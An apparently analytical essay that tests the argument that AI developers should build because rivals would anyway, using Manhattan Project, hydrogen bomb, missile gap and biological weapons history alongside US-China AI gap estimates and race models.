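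Rotblat asked colleagues, both at the time and later, why they had stayed. The most common reason was curiosity. They wanted to know whether the bomb would work and thought the debate about using it could wait until after the test. Some believed it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. These were the people with a social conscience, but he thought most of the scientists were content to let someone else decide how to use their work.

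Many scientists had joined because they feared a German bomb, but by the time that fear had gone, they had other reasons to continue, none of which depended on Germany. One was the prospect of saving lives in the Pacific. That was a serious argument, and perhaps a good one, for using the bomb against Japan, which had no prospect of building its own.

### The Soviet Union as a real rival

The Soviet Union was the one rival of the United States that could build the bomb and came to want it. Some Soviet scientists were interested before the Manhattan Project existed. In *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, Maslov (1941) drew on Soviet and foreign research to argue that a chain reaction in uranium was possible and that the military should organise work on it.

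The following year Georgy Flyorov, a physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from foreign journals. He inferred that Western scientists were working on a secret weapon and wrote to Stalin, urging him to start building an atomic bomb. Soviet intelligence confirmed that the West had a project, and in 1943 the authorities recalled Flyorov from the front, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

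The silence that Flyorov noticed had begun as an attempt to keep the bomb from Germany. Szilard wanted physicists to stop publishing on fission, but when he suggested this to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist in New York, Fermi answered "Nuts!" According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, leading American and British physicists had agreed by the spring of 1939 to hold back their papers, but Frédéric Joliot in Paris refused, and publication went on for about another year. In April 1940 an American physicist proposed a committee to censor the journals, which led to a system of control. The secrecy may have kept useful results from the Germans, but it also let Flyorov, a Soviet lieutenant, work out that there was something to hide.

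The Soviet Union would almost certainly have built the bomb anyway at some point, since it had the physicists and a strong interest in weapons, but it is much less clear that it would have done so by 1949. Stalin made the bomb an urgent national priority only after Hiroshima, and Soviet scientists worked partly from stolen American plans. Belfield thinks the wartime effort may have brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. If so, without it the first bomb might have come after Stalin's death in March 1953, when governments might have found it easier to agree on international controls.

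That estimate is a guess. It also suggests that if the Americans had never started, the Soviet Union might have been the first country with a bomb, a few years later than 1949. An American who preferred what actually happened would have needed a reason to think the Soviets would have built a bomb even if the United States had not. The same dispute returned over the hydrogen bomb, with the Soviet Union as the feared rival instead of Germany.

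### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile, a rocket that could carry a nuclear weapon to America, and then launched the Sputnik satellite, so American officials knew it could build such missiles. By the summer of 1958, the Air Force and the CIA were predicting that it would have several hundred of them by 1960 or 1961, and thousands later in the 1960s. A force of several hundred might have destroyed most American bombers on the ground. At RAND, where the Air Force paid for much of the research, the analyst Daniel Ellsberg and his colleagues worked seventy-hour weeks on how to prevent such an attack. Ellsberg was in his late twenties and didn't join the pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect a pension.

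A new intelligence estimate in June 1961 put the number of operational Soviet missiles at four, while the United States had about forty. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", but he had decided in 1958 not to build a large force of the early type.

The analysts had correctly judged what the Soviet Union could do but badly misjudged what it had chosen to do. Ellsberg saw that they had been wrong about Soviet aims as well as missile numbers. If Khrushchev had wanted to conquer the world by threatening a first strike, his only chance to get far enough ahead was between 1959 and 1962, and he had let it pass. The Americans did not slow their build-up when they learned the truth. Belfield estimates that it brought large missile forces forward by about five years, since the Soviets did not begin theirs in earnest until later.

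American intelligence had made a similar mistake about bombers a few years earlier. It expected hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers, and the United States increased its own fleet to more than 2,500. In 1956 the Soviets had 30 M-4 bombers, the model that had caused much of the alarm, and design flaws kept the M-4 from reaching the continental United States.

Readers of Belfield's essay raised two fair objections. The first was that it relied on hindsight. Someone who didn't know what Hitler had decided had to consider that he might get the bomb first, and that risk was bad enough to justify a great deal. The second was about the choice of cases. The first Soviet atomic test came sooner than American intelligence expected, so governments don't always overestimate their rivals. Belfield accepted much of this, and had already written that the atomic scientists were arguably right to begin,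 given what they knew. Two or three mistaken races are too few to show how often people are mistaken, but they do show that an entire profession can be sure of a race that isn't happening, and may carry on after finding out.

### Which companies and which country

The argument that someone else would build it anyway is strong for a single American AI company, as long as its rivals keep going. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American companies, and Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate. If Anthropic alone stopped, OpenAI would probably do much the same work within months.

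If one company refused to build it, the others might not build it either. Alberto reports that when Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down, Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support. A chief executive risks little by supporting a slowdown that hasn't happened, but these statements make it harder for any of the companies to say that its competitors would keep racing whatever it did. Because so few companies are in the lead, an agreement would also need very few signatures.

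In China, the leading AI developer keeps changing. Gul describes a changing group of dozens of companies, and hardly anyone abroad had heard of DeepSeek before its model alarmed investors in early 2025. No single company could stop Chinese AI development by refusing to take part, although the government might be able to stop it.

### How far behind China is

Since 2023, every model at the front of Epoch AI's index of general capability has been American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to fourteen months. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives a more recent estimate: the gap is about six and a half months, even though the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as China.

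People's impressions have varied much more than these measurements. In July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Anthropic's and OpenAI's best in tests of front-end coding, or building the parts of a website that users see. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found the same model significantly worse than the newest leading models at finding and exploiting software flaws. Whether China had caught up therefore depended on the skill being tested.

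The size of the gap also depends on how it is measured. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, puts the difference in performance at about 3%, the smallest on record. Stanford University's AI Index had a similar figure, 2.7%, in March. Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026) traces that figure to Arena, a ranking that scores models by how often people prefer their answers when comparing two anonymous ones. The best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model had 1,464.

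But a percentage of such a score means very little, because the scale has no natural zero. The difference in points is more informative. Under the usual formula for such rankings, a 39-point lead means that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. That is a small advantage in how much people like the answers, and it is almost no evidence about which country would build a superintelligence first.

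### What Beijing wants

It is harder to tell whether China intends to build superintelligence, or to build it first. When Amodei proposed slowing down, Xi Jinping called the idea a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, said the proposal was meant to curb China's development and protect an American monopoly. Trump also rejected it, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and Bessent had already ruled out a pause. A month later, El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) judged that neither government seemed willing to slow down.

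These remarks are weaker evidence about China than they appear. Amodei had combined his proposed slowdown with tighter limits on the chips that China can buy, and he wanted the democracies' lead to be as large as possible. A Chinese leader could reject that combination whatever he thought about superintelligence. No one has yet tested how China would respond to an offer of an American halt, though the two governments now have a dialogue on AI.

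Spending gives some idea of priorities. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five American technology companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, compared with about $102 billion for four large Chinese ones. Chinese government funds complicate the comparison, and Chinese spending is growing slightly faster. But a country straining to be first would presumably spend more than about a seventh of what its rival does, unless it couldn't get enough chips.

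*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither China's public rhetoric nor the evidence about its investment showed a race to AGI. The paper adds that in a real race, governments would be investing heavily, researchers would not move freely between the US and China, and companies would not publish their best models. Both sides have become more suspicious since 2025, but Chinese companies still publish the weights of many of their strongest models, which would be strange for a government to allow if it expected those models to bring it military dominance.

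A defender of the premise can reasonably reply that China could build superintelligence without racing for it, because its companies want better products and a series of better products might end in the same place. The German and Soviet cases don't help much here. Nobody could sell an atomic bomb or an intercontinental missile to the public, so both needed a government decision, while a commercial path to superintelligence could go a long way without one. This makes it more likely that China would get there some day. But companies following a market have less reason to do so regardless of the consequences, and they would have less to follow if the leading American companies stopped.

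### How long the delay would be

Chinese models trail American ones by six or seven months. That gap shows how quickly Chinese companies can follow American ones that are still advancing, but not how fast they would advance with nobody to follow. Even so, people often treat it as the delay that an American halt would produce. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, who was Trump's adviser on AI, as saying that the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts".

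Suppose American companies are three years from superintelligence and Chinese companies are seven months behind them. If every American company stopped today, the Chinese companies would have 43 months of work left at the current American pace. How long they actually took would depend on how fast they could work on their own.

| Chinese speed, compared with American speed now | Months until superintelligence | Delay caused by the American halt |
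|---|---|---|
| The same | 43 | 7 months |
| Three-quarters | 57 | 21 months |
| Half | 86 | 50 months |

Amodei's phrase "nearly as fast" would be fair if Chinese companies could keep up the American pace. If they moved at half that pace, the world would gain more than four years.

There is evidence that others would build it more slowly. According to 80,000 Hours, Chinese developers keep up only with American help, much of it in the form of chips and answers from American models. Heffernan reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the American advantage in computing power would by itself produce a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese companies recover roughly half of that lead through distillation, which means training their models on the answers of better ones. If American companies stopped releasing better models, Chinese companies would have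 nothing better to distil. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A company in the lead needs experiments more than anything else, and with less computing power it can run fewer of them.

Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China's other supposed advantages may not help it much in the short run. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace advanced chips. China also doesn't seem to be luring many of its scientists home, since of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

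An American halt could itself shorten the delay. Researchers left without work in California might take jobs in Beijing, and chip makers that had lost their best customers would press the government to let them sell to China. How much shorter the delay became would depend on whether the government kept its limits on chip exports. None of this applies to a company that stops alone, because its American competitors have plenty of chips.

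### Whether China would stop too

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building the technology either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He does want companies to slow down, but by no more than their lead over China. In a passage that Qian quotes, he argues that if they slowed by more than that, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead.

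This position is more careful than "we can't pause", because it leaves room for some delay that would hand nothing to China. But the lead is six or seven months, which is shorter than the extra year or two of alignment research that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the danger. Even if American companies ended distillation completely, the lead would be 13 months by the Institute for Progress's figure, just over one year. Any longer delay would depend on Chinese restraint, so it matters a great deal whether Amodei is right that China would not hold back.

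Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a rival's choice depends partly on one's own. A country that races to build AI convinces its rival to race too, and so may cause the race it feared. They oppose the view that AI is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing while the other holds back, and worst by holding back while the other races. On that view, both sides race and end up worse off than if neither had.

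They then change two of the values. They lower the value of a race between both sides, because haste makes catastrophe more likely. They also lower the value of racing alone, because the winner might not get far enough ahead to dominate anyone, and an AI system that escaped control would give its builder no advantage at all. The payoffs to one side become these:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
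|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 3 | 0 |
| You race | 3 | 1 |

Racing is now less attractive, but in this table it still never does worse than holding back, so it would be the safest option if the rival's choice were fixed. The argument against racing therefore depends on changing what the rival does.

The table can show how large that change would have to be, although its numbers are meant only as a ranking. Let *a* be the chance that the rival races if you hold back, and *b* the chance that it races if you race. Holding back is worth 3 × (1 − *a*) on average and racing is worth 3 − 2*b*, so holding back is better when *a* is less than two-thirds of *b*. If China were 90% likely to race against a racing America, an American halt would have to reduce that chance to below 60% to be worthwhile on these numbers.

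Nobody knows whether someone else would build it anyway. Amodei in effect holds that *a* is nearly as high as *b*, and he may be right that the Communist Party would distrust any American offer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race, because they don't believe any rival is certain to. They also point out that a country that holds back can still influence its rival, for example by offering an agreement or threatening to sabotage its projects. Their argument is better at showing that *a* and *b* differ than at showing by how much.

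Much of the case for staying ahead in AI is about what is at stake, not whether someone else would build it anyway. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that the political systems that create the most advanced AI will shape the rules for how everyone uses it, and that this responsibility belongs with elected governments. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated", because Amodei doesn't say how a slightly better model would turn into military domination. Anthropic could be right about the stakes, as Compton was in 1942, and we still wouldn't know what China would do if America stopped.

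### Signs that someone is assuming the premise

The inevitability premise can be true even when the people who rely on it haven't checked. But someone who has to judge such a defence can look for signs that they haven't:

- They stop looking for evidence once they have decided to build. Groves appointed a dedicated group to investigate the German project only in late 1943, more than a year after the Americans had moved to production.
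- New evidence changes how they talk about the rival but not what they do. In February 1944 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told members of Congress that America was probably in a race with the enemy. In June he told some of the same people that it *had been* in one, and the work went on as before.
- They replace the rival when the old one drops out. A project that began because of Germany continued because of Japan and, in Groves's mind, the Soviet Union.
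- They make it hard for doubters to speak. Officials sidelined Army and Navy analysts who questioned the missile gap, and then classified the estimate that disproved it above top secret.
- The people who supply the estimate gain from it. Compton may have sincerely feared a German bomb, but his memo also asked for his own programme to go faster. An AI company that warns of Chinese competition while opposing a rule that would slow it down deserves the same caution.
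- They can't say what would change their minds. On a visit to Washington, Qian met several people who wanted the United States to get further ahead of China so that it could afford to slow down, and asked them how far would be enough. None of them had a clear answer.

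## What followed when governments and scientists held back

The claim that abstaining hands the future to others is a prediction, so history can provide evidence for or against it. The useful cases are those where a government or a group of scientists could have pursued something dangerous but held back, or came close to doing so, while others remained free to continue.

### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

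After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, American officials mostly proposed more uranium, more atomic bombs and more ways to deliver them. Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, instead urged his fellow commissioners on 5 October to make a "quantum jump" and build the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super, because that was "the way to stay ahead", according to The New York Review of Books.

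An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to make light atoms fuse, and because the main fuel is cheap, its designers can keep adding more. In 1949 nobody knew how to build one. The physicist Edward Teller had been promoting the idea for years, but his design relied on heat alone and never worked (Air Force Magazine, 2015).

The Commission turned to its General Advisory Committee, nine scientists and engineers under Robert Oppenheimer, who had run Los Alamos during the war. Eight of them met on 29 and 30 October, and none would endorse an all-out effort. The General Advisory Committee (1949) still asked for more atomic bombs, including ones for the battlefield, and for work on "boosting", which uses a little fusion fuel to make an atomic bomb more efficient. It also thought that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the Super within five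 years.

The weapon's purpose troubled the committee. A bomb hundreds of times as powerful as the existing ones would devastate hundreds of square miles, so using it would kill enormous numbers of civilians. Six members, including Oppenheimer and Harvard's president, James Conant, wrote that this danger wholly outweighed any military advantage. They wanted the United States to commit unconditionally to not building the bomb.

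The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, used stronger language, calling the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". This implies that it would be harmful whoever held it, which their reasons only partly support. Anyone who used such a bomb would slaughter civilians, but a country can keep one for decades without using it, as Britain has. They also thought that the weapon's existence alone would endanger humanity. That is harder to judge, because nobody has used one in war but there have been some alarming close calls. They wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge against the weapon, and thought that if a country broke the pledge by testing one, instruments in other countries would probably detect it.

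Neither group relied on Soviet goodwill. The six doubted, wrongly, that the Soviet Union would have a Super within a decade, and they didn't expect American work on the weapon to discourage it from trying. They argued, and Fermi and Rabi agreed, that if the Soviet Union did build and use one, the United States could retaliate to comparable effect with its large stock of atomic bombs. On this view, even a worse holder could not do much with the weapon.

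Supporters of the Super thought that the Soviets would eventually build one, and that abstaining would at best make America a second-class power and at worst amount to surrender. They also saw no moral difference between this weapon and any other. Most of the commissioners sided with the committee, but the commission told Truman in a memorandum, published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, that it could not settle the question by itself. The argument was secret until November, when a senator revealed the project on television. On 31 January 1950, Truman announced that the work would go ahead.

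Oppenheimer's advice later helped end his government career. At the 1954 hearing that cost him his security clearance, he testified that the committee's opposition could not have been permanent. But according to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he admitted that the statement he signed had opposed the programme itself, not just a crash effort.

### York's estimate of what waiting would have cost

The physicist Herbert York was the first director of Livermore, the weapons laboratory that Teller helped found. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (York, 1975), he tried to work out what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice.

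He started with the actual tests. On 1 November 1952 the United States exploded Mike, the first true hydrogen bomb, with the force of 10 million tons of TNT (10 megatons). The same month it tested King, an ordinary atomic bomb enlarged to half a megaton. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that the Americans called Joe 4. Some of its energy came from fusion, but it was probably less powerful than King, and its designers could not have scaled it up to many megatons. The Soviet Union tested its first true hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

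York then assumed, pessimistically, that the Soviet Union would have ignored any American restraint. The United States would still have had King, so Joe 4 would only have let the Soviets catch up. It would also have alarmed Washington into starting a crash programme. The real programme took 33 months from Truman's decision to Mike. At the same pace, one begun in August 1953 would have reached a similar test in the spring of 1956. York thought the Americans might have been a little quicker, because by then they would have had better computers and the results of the boosting tests.

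| | What happened | Most probable alternative | Worst plausible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| First American hydrogen bomb | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| First Soviet hydrogen bomb | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |
| American lead | 3 years | Roughly 1 to 3 years | From 2 months ahead to 5 months behind |

York argued that even in the worst case, a few months would not have mattered. Going from a first test to a large stock of weapons usually takes several years, and the United States had more factories. In 1955 it had about 3,000 nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union had about 200.

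In York's most probable case, the Soviets would have been slower because they would have had no Mike test to learn from. Mike proved that someone had found a much better design, and its fallout may have contained clues about how it worked. Soviet scientists later said that they had bungled their analysis of the fallout, and exactly how they found the design is still disputed. If they learned little from Mike, York's worst plausible case becomes the likely one.

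York's most doubtful assumption is that the Americans would have found the right design as quickly after a later start. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam thought of it in early 1951, while scientists were finishing the calculations for a fusion experiment that was a response to the Soviet atomic bomb. Without that experiment, they might not have been working on the right problem. If the idea had taken two years longer, the first American test could have been delayed until the spring of 1958, and the Soviet Union could have been the only country with hydrogen bombs for almost two and a half years. York's case would then depend entirely on whether 3,000 atomic bombs were enough to deter an attack, which is probably true but doesn't follow from his dates.

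In York's imagined history, the United States also held back only until its rival tested a large bomb, about three and a half years after Truman's decision. His reconstruction is a good argument for waiting, but it is much less informative about the permanent refusal that the six had recommended.

The hope of setting an example looks even weaker. Both countries began high-priority programmes around the start of 1950, so Soviet leaders were not waiting to see what Truman would do. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for either a trick or stupidity. York himself thought there was much less than an even chance of the best outcome, in which the discovery came late enough for Eisenhower and Khrushchev to agree to do without the weapon. He still thought that chance was worth a small risk, which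 is what his dates imply it was.

### Why a rich country gave up a cheap weapon

Because the United States built the hydrogen bomb, we can only guess what might have followed if it had held back. It did end its biological weapons program, while the Soviet Union continued its own.

In the summer of 1963 Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist working as a government consultant, toured Fort Detrick, the Army's biological weapons centre in Maryland. He noticed that a building about seven storeys high had fake windows. His guide, a colonel, said the Army made anthrax spores there because they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was an excellent reason to stop. "What if you could make hydrogen bombs for a dollar a piece?" he asks in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*. Very few countries could afford strategic weapons, and that suited the United States.

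Biological weapons weren't cheap yet, but Meselson told The Harvard Crimson that he expected them to become so once somebody had done the pioneering work (*Scientists consider and act on dangers*, 1966). The student newspaper added that secrecy might not help for long, because people try harder to find a formula once they know it exists. York made the same point about the Mike test.

Meselson challenged the usual defence of building by arguing that if a weapon is expensive to invent and cheap to copy, the country that pioneers it does the expensive work for everyone else, including the people it most fears. The argument is strongest for a country that already has other ways to defend itself. It applies to AI to the extent that rivals can distil a model or download its weights for far less than it cost to develop.

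Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969 and extended the ban to toxins the following February. Meselson had sent papers to his friend Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, but other considerations also influenced the decision. Kissinger later told Meselson that a passage about the president's credibility had persuaded Nixon on toxins. The programme had just reached fruition after 25 years of work when Nixon ended it, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*.

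In April 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. Britain had also proposed on-site inspections and a ban on research. American and Soviet negotiators removed both, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014).

### What the Soviet Union got by cheating

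At the end of 1971, a few months before the Biological Weapons Convention was signed, the Soviet leadership secretly approved a massive expansion of its own biological weapons programme. The programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, some of them under Biopreparat, an organisation that was civilian in name only. According to CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, Biopreparat ran a project called Ferment to engineer germs that had never existed in nature. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, published in Strategic Studies Quarterly, puts the programme's staff at 65,000 scientists, engineers and support workers. The Soviet Union could have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year if its leaders had expected a major war.

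The United States had given up biological weapons, and the Soviet Union had signed the treaty banning them but violated it on a huge scale. Western governments got their first detailed inside account only in October 1989, when the director of a Soviet institute defected to Britain. The American and British governments then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev as many as fifteen times to close the programme, without success.

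Yet the Soviet Union seems to have gained almost nothing from its biological weapons program. Leitenberg found that it had tested 13 agents, with sprayers and small bombs for aircraft to carry. None of these could reach any part of the United States except Alaska, and he found no evidence of a germ warhead for long-range missiles. As late as 1990, the stockpile consisted of strains that had not been genetically engineered. The research cost billions of rubles and "added nothing to the country's security", according to the publisher's summary of *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg, Zilinskas and Kuhn, 2012). Soviet leaders could not threaten anyone with the weapons because they had to deny having them.

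The people the programme is known to have killed were Soviet citizens. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, and at least 66 people died. Officials blamed tainted meat. Meselson at first found this plausible, but after the Soviet Union collapsed he led a team that mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

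The American case is the best evidence that a country can abstain, be cheated and come to no harm. It is still only one case, and luck played a part. The war the Soviet military was preparing for never came. If it had, the targets would have been NATO forces in Europe, or China, so America's allies bore more of the risk of America's decision to abstain than America did. Soviet scientists might also have sold their knowledge abroad in the 1990s, though Leitenberg thinks virtually none of it spread.

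### Whether Soviet leaders believed Nixon

The Soviet program may have expanded partly because officials thought the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, who became deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote after defecting that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement.

American agencies had given Soviet leaders reason to doubt the American renunciation of biological weapons in November 1969. The FBI and the Army had been feeding Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological weapons since 1965. After the renunciation, they used a double agent to report that the biological programme was continuing in secret. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. The Soviet Union began expanding its own biological programme about six months later.

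In their 2012 book, Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote that the false reports "may have led to" the great expansion of Soviet anthrax work, according to the Bangor Daily News article *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials and scientists that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both statements could be true, since Soviet leaders might have decided to break the treaty anyway and then made more anthrax because of the false reports.

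Leitenberg also notes that the Communist Party documents he obtained never mention the deception, but they date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence about a decision made in 1971. Stronger evidence is that the Soviet Union started the programme in 1928, when no other country had one, so the programme had never depended on an American threat. Disbelief probably made the expansion easier to justify, but a sincere and well-publicised American renunciation might not have prevented it. Inspections might have done more, since Soviet officials would have had to hide dozens of sites from inspectors.

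### The pause on recombinant DNA

Biologists held back on their own initiative in July 1974. Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. These included giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or DNA from viruses that cause tumours in animals. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should still wait.

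The pause delayed biology by some months, but it didn't let anyone else take over the field. Only a few laboratories could do the experiments, their leaders mostly knew each other, and no laboratory had a product to sell yet. The request also covered only part of the research, so people had other work to do in the meantime. But the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat in the same years, and a letter in a scientific journal could not restrain a secret military programme.

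### What surveys of restraint have found

Some researchers have gone looking for such cases. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects situations in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but didn't pursue it because of harms that would fall mainly on other people. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, draws lessons from three of them:

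- Geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for about a thousandth of the cost. Climate scientists and activists have effectively prevented the research.
- Many countries have blocked or slowed the building of nuclear power plants, in some cases at a cost of tens of billions of dollars a year.
- Deliberately infecting volunteers might have brought forward COVID-19 vaccines by more than a month, but nobody ran such a trial until regulators had approved several vaccines on the basis of ordinary ones.

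Korzekwa attributes much of this to social norms, especially when regulators enforce them. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would risk more than a fine, because doctors might refuse to deal with it again. Regulators are also cautious because they get blamed when something they approved goes wrong but receive little credit when it goes well. Scientists can strongly influence a field while it is young. Most climate researchers avoided geoengineering until 2006, when the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen published a paper on it. Within two years, the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold.

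The restraint was not necessarily wise. Korzekwa thinks public support for the present nuclear safety rules is "gravely mistaken", and AI Impacts estimates that resistance to nuclear power causes thousands of deaths a year.

Korzekwa mainly doubts that anyone was really tempted to go ahead. Earlier vaccines would have saved many lives, but Pfizer could not have collected most of that value. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which a power company can't charge for. A technology isn't hard to resist when its benefits go to other people. Korzekwa expects AI companies to keep more of the value they create, which would make AI harder to resist.

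The vaccine case is a small test of whether caution lets others get ahead. Russia and China relaxed some of their rules and approved vaccines before Western countries did. Their vaccines were less effective, according to AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, because the best medical research was still in the West. Caution made the West slower, but it kept its lead in quality, though it may have been able to wait only because it was already ahead.

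Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of AI, counted about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, abandoned or never built a technology, and said that many needed much more investigation. The examples in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) include radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and a bomb Teller proposed that would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Some of the explanations are open to question. For instance, Maas suggests that electric cars lost to petrol ones in the early twentieth century because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine, but the batteries of the time were also poor.

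Both surveys have a selection problem, because the researchers searched for cases of restraint. To know how common restraint is, one also needs to know how often people were seriously tempted. With 200 serious temptations, 160 cases of restraint would mean that people resisted 80% of the time, but with 16,000 it would be 1%. Maas worries about undercounting restraint, because history books cover the weapons that people built and leave the others to footnotes, if they appear at all. Historians may also assume that a weapon nobody built would never have worked. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

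Maas counts between 31 and 38 countries whose governments undertook or considered nuclear weapons programmes. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and South Africa built some and later dismantled them. So between about two-thirds and three-quarters of these programmes never produced a bomb. This is much more restraint than one would expect from the inevitability premise, but it is evidence about the spread of a weapon that others already had, and none of those countries could have kept the bomb out of the world by refusing to build it.

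### When holding back was cheap

The United States could have waited to build the hydrogen bomb because it had atomic bombs, and it could give up anthrax weapons because by 1969 it also had hydrogen bombs. Many of the countries that dropped their nuclear programmes had a powerful ally to protect them, but Ukraine had none. By 1996 it had given up the nuclear weapons it inherited from the Soviet Union, in return for assurances from Russia and others that they would respect its borders. Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine never had full control of the weapons, so keeping them might not have protected it, but many Ukrainians regret the decision.

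If the United States held back on AI, its nuclear weapons would be only a partial substitute. They would still deter an open attack by a country with better AI, unless that AI made it possible to disable them. They would not stop a rival from becoming much richer or breaking into American computers.

Restraint also depends on how useful the technology is. Germ weapons are slow and hard to aim, and a country with nuclear weapons has little need of them. Maas found that restraint was more likely when a technology took a long time to build, had uncertain benefits and produced nothing profitable along the way. He thinks AI mostly lacks these features.

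Only a few companies can build leading AI systems, which should make restraint easier. In this they are a little like the biologists of 1974, although they have far more money at stake and trust each other less. Outsiders may also find it hard to see who is complying. Korzekwa notes that a data centre training a dangerous model can look much like one updating a search engine, whereas nobody can build a nuclear power plant unnoticed.

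The people who held back also tended to refuse something narrow. Oppenheimer's committee opposed building the hydrogen bomb but asked for more atomic bombs, and Berg's group postponed a few kinds of experiment. Refusing to build superintelligence while continuing to improve and sell less capable AI would be closer to these cases than giving up AI altogether. But research that is still allowed can lead to the technology that was refused. York thought the research on boosting that the committee supported would very probably have led to the hydrogen bomb eventually.

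Biological weapons are also a poor guide to AI because an accident with them can stay local. The Sverdlovsk leak killed people near the plant, so the United States was safe from its rival's mistake. Mirror bacteria would spread beyond the country that made them, and so would a superintelligence that nobody could control. To be safe, a country that refused to build either would also have to persuade its rivals to refuse.

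## Calculating what one more developer changes

According to premise 4 of the defence, a careful developer's participation improves the outcome more than it worsens the race. Developers mostly talk about who finishes first, while researchers who model AI races mathematically have mostly studied how competition affects everyone's caution.

### Why competitors take risks

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

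Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is small, the teams are nearly equal in capability, and taking risks is the main way to win.

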